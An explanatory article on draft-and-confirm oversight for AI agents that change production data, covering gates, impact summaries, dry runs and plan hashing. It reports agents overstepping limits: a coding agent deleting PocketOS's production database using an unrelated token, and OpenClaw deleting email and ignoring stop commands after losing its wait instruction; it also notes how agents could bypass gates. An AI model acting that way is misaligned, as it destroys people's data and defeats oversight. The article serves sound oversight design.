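# Draft-and-confirm oversight for AI agents that change production data

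## What happens when an AI agent changes live data

Draft-and-confirm oversight is a way of supervising AI agents that work on live computer systems. The agent produces a draft, which is a stored, editable description of a change, and a person must confirm it before any software applies the change. A draft may cover a single customer's address or the settings of several hundred databases at once. Most of the difficulty comes from drafts that cover hundreds of items.

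An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as database queries or cloud commands. A chatbot only returns text, so a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. An agent can search files, use login keys and contact outside services, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains, so a wrong guess can become a wrong action without anyone stepping in. Mistakes can do the most harm when they affect production data, the live records and settings that a service and its users depend on. Engineers usually test changes first in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service.

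### From a sentence to a changed record

Suppose an engineer types a request to keep backups of the "orders" database for 30 days instead of 7. The harness, the program that runs the agent, sends the engineer's request to the model with a list of the available tools and their arguments. The model can only output text, so it can't access the database directly. It outputs a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case, the call looks up the orders database. The harness executes the call by sending a request to the database provider's API, the interface programs use to give a service instructions. It then adds the provider's response to the model's next input.

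The model then outputs another tool call, which sets the retention period to 30 days. The harness sends the request, and the provider checks that it carries a valid credential and changes the stored value from 7 to 30. This call is a write, meaning it changes stored data or settings, whereas the lookup only read them. Finally, the model outputs a sentence reporting that the job is done.

After the engineer's first sentence, this loop can run without a person. A designer can add one at four points, the earliest of which is the plan. Before any tool runs, the harness can have the model write out its planned steps and wait for approval. Reviewing the plan takes the person little effort, but the model writes it before looking anything up, and its later calls can depart from it.

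The harness can also stop at individual tool calls. In *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, Cloudflare's guide for developers building agents on its cloud, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent's code reaches that tool, the runtime records the pending operation with its arguments and halts. Once a person approves, the code runs again from the start, using logged results instead of repeating earlier calls, and makes the approved call. The pending request survives a dropped connection, so the person can answer later. For slower decisions, Cloudflare has a separate mechanism that can hold a task for months.

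With a draft, the call to set the retention period stores a proposal without changing the live data. The person reviewing the draft can compare the old and new values, correct the number, and then confirm or reject the draft. Code called a gate blocks the write until the required confirmation exists.

The last opportunity to check a change is after the agent has made it. For the orders database, checking then is probably good enough, since anyone can set 30 back to 7. For a deletion, it helps only if the old data still exists somewhere.

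### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and most of the press repeated his account. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud platform that hosts applications and databases for developers who do not want to manage servers.

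Crane describes the task as routine work in the staging environment. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. To do that, it needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends with each request in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

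A single request to Railway's API deleted a volume that held production data. The request named the operation, volumeDelete, and the volume's identifier, and the API carried it out without a confirmation step. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

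The story became famous because, when Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. This "confession" is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, because a model asked such a question will generate a plausible explanation that may not describe what actually led to the call. It is more useful to know that, by Crane's account, both Cursor's standard instructions and his own project rules already warned against this kind of action. Instructions in a prompt are, in his words, "advisory, not enforcing", and Techzine drew the same lesson.

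Four days after the deletion, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. He agrees with Crane that the API treated the request like any other because the token was valid. They disagree on other points about the token, on the backups and, to some extent, on what protection already existed.

Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones were available. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment, and outside applications can get finer permissions through a separate sign-in system. Crane's token had account-wide access, the broadest level, and Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. But a narrower token would not have given Crane the limit he thought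 he had, which was permission to change domains but not to delete a disk. As Abdelwahab describes them, the account, workspace and project levels limit where a token works and do not separate those two actions.

Railway's account is in one way more damaging than Crane's, because it shows that Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard. Deletions through the API, which the agent used, had no such delay, and coding agents will often work through the API. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours.

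Crane believed the backups were gone, with good reason. Railway's documentation page *Backups* says that wiping a volume deletes all backups, and its *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only copies customers have exported elsewhere will survive a volume's deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up their own. Neither documentation page mentions these offsite backups.

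The data was eventually restored. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, and both men agree on this. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine's report that some of the data could not be fully recovered seems to describe the situation before the restoration. The outcome is not very reassuring, though, because PocketOS recovered through a copy its founder did not know about, after a public complaint had reached the head of the company.

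Would a confirmation step have prevented it? Crane's first demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or an email to a person. The condition matters. If the API had merely required an extra field with the word "yes" in it, the model could have filled that in along with everything else. But a human reviewer needs something to go on, and this request contained only the name of an operation and an identifier beginning 3d2c42fb. It did not mention production, customers or backups. An engineer who believed the agent was tidying up staging could easily have approved it. (Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor's own settings called for approval before it ran commands.)

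PocketOS was not the only company to lose data this way. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* compares its loss with one in 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed a live database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a later case in which an agent on the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data. In Latent Space's interview *Railway*, Cooper says that an agent with access to production infrastructure and no safe way to work on copies will eventually destroy the database.

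### An example with 240 databases

The PocketOS agent did something nobody had requested. An agent can also cause a loss by doing exactly what the request says, which is harder to guard against. The following example is fictional, and later sections return to it.

Suppose a company runs 240 databases, and an engineer tells an agent to set backup retention to 30 days on all of them. Retention is how long the provider keeps each backup before deleting it. Railway, for example, keeps daily backups for 6 days and monthly ones for 89 days. Of the company's databases, 180 keep their backups for 7 days, 54 for 90 days, and 6 for 365 days because of a legal hold, a duty to preserve records that may matter in a lawsuit or an investigation. When someone shortens the retention period, the provider permanently deletes every backup older than the new limit.

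| Databases | Retention now | Retention after | Effect on existing backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7 days | 30 days | No deletions; the store of backups grows over the next 23 days |
| 54 | 90 days | 30 days | Permanent loss of 60 days of backups per database |
| 6 (legal hold) | 365 days | 30 days | Permanent loss of 335 days of backups per database |

If each database is backed up once a day, the request destroys 3,240 backups on the 54 databases and 2,010 on the 6, or 5,250 in all. The request is an improvement for three quarters of the databases, and the engineer may well have intended only that improvement.

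Each of the 240 tool calls names a database and gives the number 30. Whether a call adds protection or destroys evidence depends on the old value, which the call doesn't include. An engineer who approves the plan sees one reasonable sentence, while one who approves call by call sees the same number each time, with nothing to mark the six calls that matter. A draft could show the old and new values side by side (a diff), and the engineer could remove those six before confirming the rest. But 240 rows are a lot to read, and a single batched confirmation, which covers changes to many resources, would approve every row at once. Inspection afterwards comes too late for the backups. The engineer can change the setting back to 365 days the next morning, but only 30 days of backups will remain for the provider to add to.

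People who build and run such systems disagree about how to handle a request like this. Some would make every write a draft, so that no change reaches production until a person has seen what it would do. Others would ask for confirmation only when a change is risky. Cloudflare, for example, advises developers to require confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, though it counts data changes among them. Still others would have software review the changes, using either fixed rules or another model, arguing that software does not get tired by the 240th item. Some engineers would rather rely on undo and hard limits, such as delayed deletion and narrow credentials, so that a mistake nobody catches does no lasting damage.

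Much of this disagreement is factual. It depends on whether people catch a bad change when a system asks them to confirm it, and on how much of a large batch one person can really check. In this case, the second question is whether an engineer with 240 rows on the screen, 180 of them harmless, will find the six.

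## The case for making every change a draft first

An engineer can't spot the six databases under legal hold in time if the agent has already changed them. This is why some people want every write to begin as a draft, even writes that look harmless.

The best argument for having no exceptions is that a rule for choosing which changes people review has to be written before those changes exist. A rule that picked out deletions would have missed the retention request, because a call that sets a number to 30 doesn't look like a deletion. Making every write a draft removes the need for such a rule. It also lets the reviewer discard a mistake before it changes any data, whether the agent misread the request or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection). And the person who made the request can compare a specific change with what they wanted, which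 is easier than describing it perfectly in the first place.

### The life of a draft

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this view into a specification for a gateway, a server that handles every request an agent makes to an application. Pimcore, a platform companies use to manage product data, images and web pages, already ships something similar. Its documentation page *HITL Proposals* explains the process (HITL is short for "human in the loop").

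To change retention on the orders database, the agent submits the name of the relevant tool and two arguments, the database and the number 30. The server checks whether the agent has permission to request this. Under OpenPort, a request that fails the check gets an error and produces no draft, so reviewers don't spend time on changes the agent had no right to make. A request that passes becomes a draft, unless an administrator has switched on automatic execution for a limited time. If the agent asks for immediate execution without meeting the conditions, the server stores a draft instead, a rule Zhu and colleagues call "fail closed into draft".

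The draft holds the tool name and arguments, the agent's identity, the tool's risk level and the permissions in force at the time. The retention setting is still 7 days.

Pimcore validates the proposed values in a dry run, which tests the change without making it, and then stores the proposal. It returns only an identifier to the model because, according to Pimcore, models sometimes drop or invent fields when they copy long structured data. The review screen and the code that later applies the change both load the values from Pimcore's database, so the reviewer sees the same values that will reach the live record. The agent may write a short caption for the proposal, but it doesn't write the comparison, which shows the current value on the left and the proposed value on the right.

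The reviewer then decides. OpenPort gives every draft one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Waiting for a decision, with no effect so far | Confirmed or canceled |
| Confirmed | Approved for execution | Failed |
| Canceled | Rejected by the reviewer | None |
| Failed | The server tried to apply the change and could not | None |

The server records the outcome of a change in a separate execution record, not in the draft's state, so an agent that finds its draft "confirmed" can't yet report that the job is done.

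Permissions and data may change before a reviewer approves the agent's request. On approval, Pimcore therefore checks the permissions again and compares the record's modification date with the one it stored, so that it doesn't overwrite somebody else's newer edit. OpenPort can also use hashes to tie a draft to its computed impact and to the state of the data. The server should then apply the change exactly once, because repeating a change such as a refund costs money, even if others, such as setting retention to 30, are harmless to repeat. OpenPort lets the agent attach a unique key to each intended write. If the connection drops and the agent repeats the request with the same key, the server returns the earlier result instead of running the tool again.

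Finally, the server records the outcome. Every execution record must point to exactly one draft, even when the change ran automatically, and the log includes who approved the change. An investigator can then trace a bad value back to the original proposal and the person who approved it.

An approved change can also fail halfway. Some of Pimcore's changes alter the structure of the data in several steps that the software can't undo. If a later step fails, Pimcore marks the proposal as partially applied, lists the steps that succeeded, and offers a button the user can click to have the agent propose the rest. None of OpenPort's four states represents a partially applied change.

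Most of the evidence for draft-and-confirm oversight shows only that engineers can build it. Zhu and colleagues tested version 0.1.0 of their own small implementation, which passed its 20 unit tests, including tests of draft creation and approval. They had not yet written a dedicated test for repeated requests, and they don't claim that the software is ready for production. Pimcore's documentation describes a shipped product but gives no figures on how often its users catch errors.

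### Editing compared with yes or no

Many systems only let the user confirm or reject a proposed change. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares this design with an editable one, using an assistant that books time off for employees. In the first design, the employee sees the proposed request and its values, then clicks Confirm or Reject. In the second, which AWS calls return of control, the agent passes the values to the application, which displays them as a form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can change the date before submitting.

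A form and a good yes/no prompt both show the employee the arguments, but they differ when the change is nearly right. With a form, the employee corrects the wrong field and the others stay as they were. With a yes/no prompt, the employee has to reject the request, explain the problem, wait for another attempt and read the new version in full, since the model may have changed something else. Employees may be tempted to approve the nearly right version and fix it afterwards, which is a poor habit to encourage when some writes are permanent.

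An edit also gives the agent an example of what the user meant. Suppose the engineer changes the retention on the orders database from 30 days to 35. The harness can include the corrected value in the model's next input, and the model can propose 35 for the next database too. If the engineer rejects the draft without explanation, the agent can't tell whether the objection was to the number, the database or the whole idea.

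But an edit doesn't include its reason. The engineer may want 35 days only for orders, because of a monthly report, and an agent that copied the number everywhere would be wrong. Pimcore's Refine option lets the user write what should change, adds that text to the conversation, and has the agent produce a new proposal. This takes longer, and the user has to review again, but the agent gets an explanation as well as a number. OpenPort's reviewer can only approve or reject. Because the reviewer can't edit the draft or ask for a new one, OpenPort lacks one of the main advantages of using drafts.

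Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* describes a mixture of the two designs. Glean sells a workplace assistant that can update other companies' applications. Users first see a panel with Allow and Cancel buttons. For a Salesforce customer record, clicking Allow opens an editable preview, but for actions that create Google or Microsoft documents, emails or spreadsheets, it carries out the action. This inconsistency is risky because a user who has learned to expect a preview will sometimes find that clicking Allow has already carried out the action.

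Editing a draft also creates a new way to make a mistake. In AWS's example, an employee with 5 days of leave asks for 3, and the agent checks the request against the balance. The employee then changes the 3 to 100 in the form. The agent's check doesn't cover the new number, so AWS tells developers to validate the final values in the application's API.

When someone edits an agent's draft, the server should treat the result as a new draft, because even a valid value can cause data loss. Suppose the agent drafts a change to the orders database's backup retention from 7 days to 30, which would delete nothing. The engineer means to change the 30 to 35 but types 3, which would permanently delete four days of backups. Both 30 and 3 may be valid settings, and an impact summary computed for the first draft would still show no deletions. The server should therefore check the values and permissions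 again, recompute the impact, and ask for confirmation of the version it will apply. It should also keep the agent's original values so that the log shows which ones the person changed.

### Can only a person supply the intent?

The draft-first view assumes that changes need checking against what the user wanted, and that a person should do the checking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this assumption, based on a review of 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026.

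Of the 21 systems, 16 let users restrict what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, and 14 let users write policies for it. None uses what Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring, in which software compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't fit, though five of the academic papers propose systems that do. Wang and colleagues conclude that human participation is indispensable, and give five reasons.

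The most convincing argument for making every change a draft first is that requests are imprecise. A request like "fix this bug" gives a model that checks the agent's actions little to compare them with. The 240 databases are an even harder case, because the request is precise but wrong. A model that compared the agent's calls with that request would approve them all.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that no model, however capable, can resolve some ambiguities, because the request lacks the necessary information. In a study they cite, letting agents ask the user questions improved task success by up to 74 percent. This is a good argument for asking, but the user doesn't always have the missing information. A company that puts a database under legal hold will normally have a record of it, which an agent could look up, but the engineer may never have heard of the hold. In that case,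 the draft helps by showing the number 365 to someone who might question it. In another study they cite, software predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. Software can therefore infer a lot about what people want, but an error in roughly one decision out of seven is far too many for deletions.

Their next concern is that text that misleads the agent may also mislead a model judging it. This is a serious problem for a judge that reads everything the agent has read, but less so for one that sees only a structured tool call, and Wang and colleagues accept that judges may be suitable for such narrow work. Human reviewers can be misled too, because if they rely on a description written by the agent, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the description. This is a reason to have the server compute the comparison, whether a person or a model reviews it.

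They also argue that people express their intent more reliably than a model can infer it. Their example is a rule that lets an agent read files only inside one project folder, which software can check exactly. The argument is persuasive for rules, but clicking Approve expresses what someone wants only if they understood the change. An engineer who approved PocketOS's deletion after seeing only an operation name and a volume identifier would have expressed very little about what they wanted.

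The weakest reason is the count of 21 systems. Wang and colleagues call it "a natural experiment", but they counted features and didn't compare outcomes, such as how much damage agents did with and without approval. Companies may favor approval prompts because they are easy to build, or because a user who clicked Allow shares the blame. The count also depends on public documentation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use mechanisms they don't disclose.

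Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't make the human check unnecessary, because greater capability can't supply missing context and doesn't stop attacks on a judge. They are only partly right about missing context. A better model still won't have information that nobody has written down, but it may more reliably detect that the information is missing and ask for it before drafting anything.

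The survey supports involving a person more strongly than it supports drafting every write. It found that LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets users approve, edit or reject an action, while the most common design lets them allow or deny it, with an option to remember the answer. Each click on "always allow" permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. The survey also describes users who face dozens of prompts in one coding task as "OK-button machines", and one of its main proposals is to ask only about riskier actions. A defender of drafts can answer that those prompts mostly show a raw command on a single line, and that people may read a clear before-and-after comparison more carefully. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

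### Why an instruction to ask first isn't a gate

The simplest way to get drafts is to tell the agent to propose changes and wait for approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described trying this with OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his blog.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's input limit. By her account, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Her screenshots show her telling it to stop three times in three minutes, while it continued. She had to run to the agent's computer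 to stop it.

The evidence for this is her own account and her screenshots. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, according to its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. The amount of email deleted is also uncertain. The OECD entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts it at hundreds of messages, but an AI system generated that summary. A speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The screenshots don't support that, since the most drastic command in them was meant to trash only messages older than 15 February that weren't on a list to keep.

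Yue's explanation of the cause is plausible but incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she says she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. The main lesson of the case doesn't depend on the exact cause. Her instruction to wait and her messages to stop were both text for the model to read, and no code prevented the deletions if the model failed to follow them.

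Wang and colleagues call this kind of safeguard "LLM self-compliance". They found it in 5 of the 14 systems with policies, including in the rules files that users give to Claude Code and Cursor. They consider it no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. PocketOS also had such rules.

A gate in the server works even if the agent loses its instructions. Pimcore puts its tools for proposing changes in one group and its tools for writing directly in another, so an agent that has only the first group can't change a record. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a similar gate in a business system with 85 tools, where the server holds any request above a certain level of risk until a person approves it. Developers have to build such a gate themselves. Pan and Hou point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, leaves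 authorization entirely to each tool.

The agent must also be unable to confirm its own drafts. OpenPort requires that an agent's credentials are never enough to approve a high-risk write, and in Pimcore an account that runs unattended tasks can't apply its own proposals. These safeguards fail if the agent can use the reviewer's login, for example by controlling a browser where the reviewer is signed in.

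The gate also doesn't help if an agent can get around it. Zhu and colleagues assume that agents can reach the application's database only through the gateway. PocketOS's agent called Railway's API directly, so only a gate in the API itself could have held the deletion for confirmation. A gate on the tools that PocketOS had intended the agent to use would have made no difference.

### Changes that don't fit into a draft

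Yue's inbox also shows a problem with drafts. In her screenshots, the agent searches and deletes email by running text commands on her computer, using the same general tool for both. OpenClaw lets users block individual tools, as Wang and colleagues note, but blocking this one would have stopped the searches too.

A tool for setting retention has named arguments, so a server can look up the current value and show it beside the proposed one. A tool that runs any command or script has one argument, the code. The server can store the code and show it to a reviewer, but the code may loop over every database and calculate the new values as it runs. The reviewer then has to predict the effects by reading the code. Wang and colleagues observe that technical users can often judge a raw command, but other users typically can't.

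One remedy is to run the script on a copy of the data, if a suitable one exists, and show what changed. Another is to replace the general tool with narrow ones, as Pimcore does with its ten types of proposal. The agent can then make only the kinds of change that somebody has built a tool for, so it loses some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

Changes that depend on each other are also awkward to draft. Glean gives the example of an agent that creates a document and then posts a link to it in a project tracker. The agent can't complete the second draft until the document exists, so Glean asks the user to confirm twice. Pimcore avoids this by letting a proposal refer to new items by temporary names. The user reviews the whole set, and the software then creates the items in the right order.

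The most serious practical objection is delay. Suppose a bad setting stops a shop from taking payments at three in the morning, and an agent finds the correct value within a minute. If every change has to be a draft, the shop can't take payments until somebody wakes up and confirms the fix. The problem is milder for scheduled agents, which often run when nobody is at the screen. Glean lets scheduled agents run a small set of write actions without confirmation and can notify a user when another action is waiting for approval.

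OpenPort's answer is to let an administrator turn on automatic execution for a limited time. The administrator can restrict it to certain tools, and a high-risk change also needs a written justification. When the time runs out, new requests become drafts again. This would get the payments working sooner, but the administrator has to decide which tools can run unreviewed before seeing what the agent will do with them. While automatic execution is on, the company depends on the kind of advance rule that drafting every change was supposed to make unnecessary.

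## How an impact summary is computed and tied to the change

An impact summary describes what a drafted change would affect. For example, a call that sets retention to 30 days doesn't include the old value, so software has to look it up for the summary before a reviewer can judge the draft.

### What a summary should contain

Adragent's *Confirm-before-apply* describes an impact summary in a working product, an AI assistant that changes hotel room rates and availability. The summary shows the operation, every property, room or rate plan it would affect, the date range, and the current and proposed values side by side. It also lists side effects, such as pausing three updates to outside sales channels.

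Two things that matter a great deal for production data are missing from that list: which effects nobody can undo, and what the software couldn't find out. If a summary leaves these out, a reviewer may assume there is nothing to worry about. For the 240 databases, a fuller summary could look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Change | Set backup retention to 30 days |
| Targets | 240 databases, with a link to the full list of names and identifiers |
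| Before and after | 180 databases go from 7 days to 30, 54 from 90 days to 30, and 6 from 365 days to 30 |
| Knock-on effects | Backup storage for the 180 databases, and its cost, will grow over the next 23 days |
| Cannot be undone | Permanent deletion of 5,250 backups: 3,240 from the 54 databases and 2,010 from the 6 databases under legal hold |
| Unknown | Whether copies of these backups exist elsewhere; whether there are legal holds that nobody has entered in the company's records |

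If the provider makes one backup a day, changing retention from r days to n days deletes max(0, r − n) backups. The deletion figures come from this rule, which a developer has to write. Software that only compares settings would report "90 → 30" but not that backups would be deleted.

The legal holds need another lookup, in whatever system the company uses to record them. Without it, the summary would show that six databases have unusually long retention but not why, and the reviewer couldn't take the holds into account.

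### Comparing current and proposed values

The simplest way to compute a summary is to read each target's current value and put it next to the proposed one. Pimcore's review screen does this for a single record, and Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, does it for whole systems. Engineers describe the infrastructure they want in text files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the live resources, compares them with the files, and proposes actions that would make the two match.

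The comparison is useful partly because it can reveal changes nobody asked for. In one hands-on test in *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021), someone working outside Terraform switched on public addresses for part of a network. The engineer's files didn't mention that setting, so Terraform used the default, "off", and the next plan proposed switching it off again. A reviewer who had requested an unrelated change would at least see the extra line in the plan.

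In another test, an administrator added a second section to the same network. Terraform's plan didn't include it, because Terraform compares only the resources that its files describe. HashiCorp also lets engineers skip reading the live resources to save time, but warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. Skipping that step would be a poor choice for the retention request, because the reviewer needs the old values.

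Even an accurate diff covers only the values it compares. It won't show that another program will delete backups when a setting changes, that the database will automatically update a second table, or that a customer will get an email.

### Dry runs on the server

In a server-side dry run, the server processes a request almost as if it were real but doesn't store the result. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, supports this for requests that create, change or delete a resource. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, the client adds the parameter dryRun=All to the normal request. The server then fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object, runs its admission controllers, which are programs that can alter or reject a request, and validates the result. The response contains the object the server would have stored, or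 an error.

A dry run can reveal that a company rule forbids the new value, which a plain diff would miss. But an admission controller might make a permanent change during the dry run, such as writing to another system. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) says the server processes a dry run only if every admission controller has declared that it causes no side effects in that mode. This safeguard depends on developers making that declaration truthfully.

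Some values in the response will probably differ in the real run, including identifiers, timestamps, some network addresses and any field an admission controller has set. More importantly, a dry run omits everything that happens after storage. After Kubernetes stores an object, separate programs called controllers often change the running system to match it. According to the documentation for Knative, an extension to Kubernetes, controllers don't do this in a dry run and the server doesn't contact external systems. If a Kubernetes object held the retention setting and a controller deleted old backups, a dry run would return the number 30 and show no deletions.

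Dry runs also miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. Kubernetes accepts updates to one object at a time, and a dry run isn't saved, so the next one doesn't take it into account. Suppose the company has enough storage left for longer backups on only 100 databases. The server could test all 180 increases one by one and approve each, even though there isn't enough storage for all of them.

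Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can run its own dry runs can also skip the draft and make the change. It is safer for the gateway to hold the credential and do the dry run for the agent.

### Saving the plan and applying it later

After a dry run, the server must process the request again to make the change, and the result may be different. Terraform can avoid this by saving its plan to a file and later carrying out the operations in that file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the file contains the final result of the planning options, so nobody can add new ones when applying it. HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan "speculative" and advises teams to recheck the final plan before applying it.

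Terraform's plans also mark values that can't be predicted before the change is applied. In a HashiCorp tutorial, the plan includes a name that will be randomly generated, and prints "(known after apply)" in its place. Any impact summary could use a similar marker.

Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, because it treats being given the plan file as approval. This works well if the person who supplies the file has read the plan. But an agent with permission to run the command could save a plan and apply it immediately, even if the plan deletes things. A company using such an agent therefore needs a check outside Terraform, such as a separate account that applies only confirmed plans. It also has to restrict access to the plan files, because they can contain passwords in plain text.

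Terraform checks whether a saved plan is out of date. It keeps a record of the resources it manages, and each version of that record has a serial number. A forum answer, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that the plan file includes the serial number of the version it was based on. If the latest version has a different number, Terraform will not apply the plan.

However, this number counts changes to Terraform's record, and somebody can change the infrastructure without updating the record. In *terraform apply when external change happens*, the tester saved a plan to enlarge a server from "micro" to "medium", resized it to "small" directly through AWS, then applied the plan. Terraform didn't detect the resize and made the server medium. This did no harm because the tester wanted a medium server. But if someone had raised a database's retention to 365 days in the provider's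 dashboard at a lawyer's request, applying a plan saved earlier could lower it to 30 days in the same way. The test dates from December 2021, and later versions of Terraform may behave differently.

### Inspecting a transaction before it commits

Software can also preview an agent's update by running it inside a database transaction, which is a group of changes that the database either makes permanent together (a commit) or discards together (a rollback). The software queries the changed rows and shows them to a reviewer before committing or rolling back.

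Inspecting the data before the transaction commits reveals knock-on effects inside the database, including those of triggers, which are code that the database runs automatically when certain data change. In PostgreSQL, a trigger runs in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, and a rollback reverses both. If deleting a customer causes a trigger to delete the customer's invoices, the reviewer can see that the invoices are missing while a rollback can still restore them. But developers can postpone some triggers until the end of the transaction, so their effects may come after the inspection.

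A rollback reverses only the database's own changes. If the update causes a program to send an email or charge a card, the rollback can't undo it. Other programs react only after the commit, so the reviewer won't see what they will do. The provider's deletion of old backups would probably fall into this group, since the backups aren't rows in the database.

Keeping a transaction open during human review can also delay other people's work, because they generally can't change the affected rows until it ends. The software could instead roll the transaction back immediately, show the reviewer what it found, and run the update again after approval. But the data may have changed by then, so the second run may have different effects.

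### Why the agent shouldn't write the summary

An agent's description of its own change can be wrong, although letting the agent write it would be much less work. For the retention request, the agent might write "Extends backup retention to 30 days on all 240 databases." This closely matches what the engineer asked for, but it is false for 60 of the databases. The agent can't know this without looking up the old values, and even then it may still make mistakes when it summarizes 240 rows.

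The system that will make the change can read the current values directly, applies the same rule to every row, and has the reliable record of what happened. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience with agents at an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommends that an agent's plan, its memory of an approval, or its statement that a task is complete should never replace the system's own record. As Yue's inbox shows, compaction can remove an instruction to wait from an agent's memory. It can also reduce a conversation to "the user approved the retention change" without recording which version the user saw.

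A summary from the server can still be wrong. In OpenPort, a high-risk tool can include its own code for computing the impact, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete computation can weaken the protection. A summary that omits backup deletions may be worse than no summary, because it looks official. The agent's description is still useful for explaining why the agent proposed the change, provided the screen labels it as the agent's.

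### Tying the confirmation to one change

Even with a good summary, software can execute a different change from the one a person approved. For example, a model asked to make an approved call may write out the arguments again and get one wrong.

OpenPort prevents this with a step called preflight. The agent sends the server the tool name and arguments, and the server computes the impact without making the change. It then produces a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the change:

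h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

- t is the tool, here the one that sets retention.
- x is the payload, meaning the arguments. Here these are the identifiers of the 240 databases and the number 30.
- I(t, x) is the impact the server computes for that tool and payload, such as the deletion of 5,250 backups.
- C writes all of this in one standard format, so that the same data always produce the same text, even if the fields arrive in a different order.
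- H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a different string, and finding another text with the same string is practically impossible.

When a company's policy requires preflight, the agent must include the hash h in its request to execute the change. The server computes the hash again and refuses the request if the two differ. They will differ if the model has left out a database, typed 3 instead of 30, or proposed something with a different computed impact. To make such slips less likely, the server can store the payload and give the agent a short-lived identifier for it, so the model doesn't have to write out 240 identifiers again. The hash only identifies the change, so the server still needs its own record that a person confirmed it.

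A simpler version ties approval to the requested action and leaves out its impact. In *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that queries a company's data and displays the results as charts. Each approval covers one tool name and its exact arguments, so a changed query or date range needs a new approval. They argue that this is stronger than merely showing a confirmation message. The prototype behaved as specified in all ten of their fault tests, one of which involved changed arguments. This is limited evidence for production changes, because the prototype's queries only read the company's data. The approach also can't detect a change in the data, since a request to set retention to 30 has the same arguments even if the data has changed in the meantime.

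### When the data change after confirmation

Suppose the engineer sees the summary, removes the six databases under legal hold, and at 11 a.m. confirms the change to the other 234. The company applies such changes at 6 p.m. At 2 p.m., the legal department places a seventh database under hold and raises its retention from 90 days to 365. The engineer's confirmation is now stale because the data it refers to have changed.

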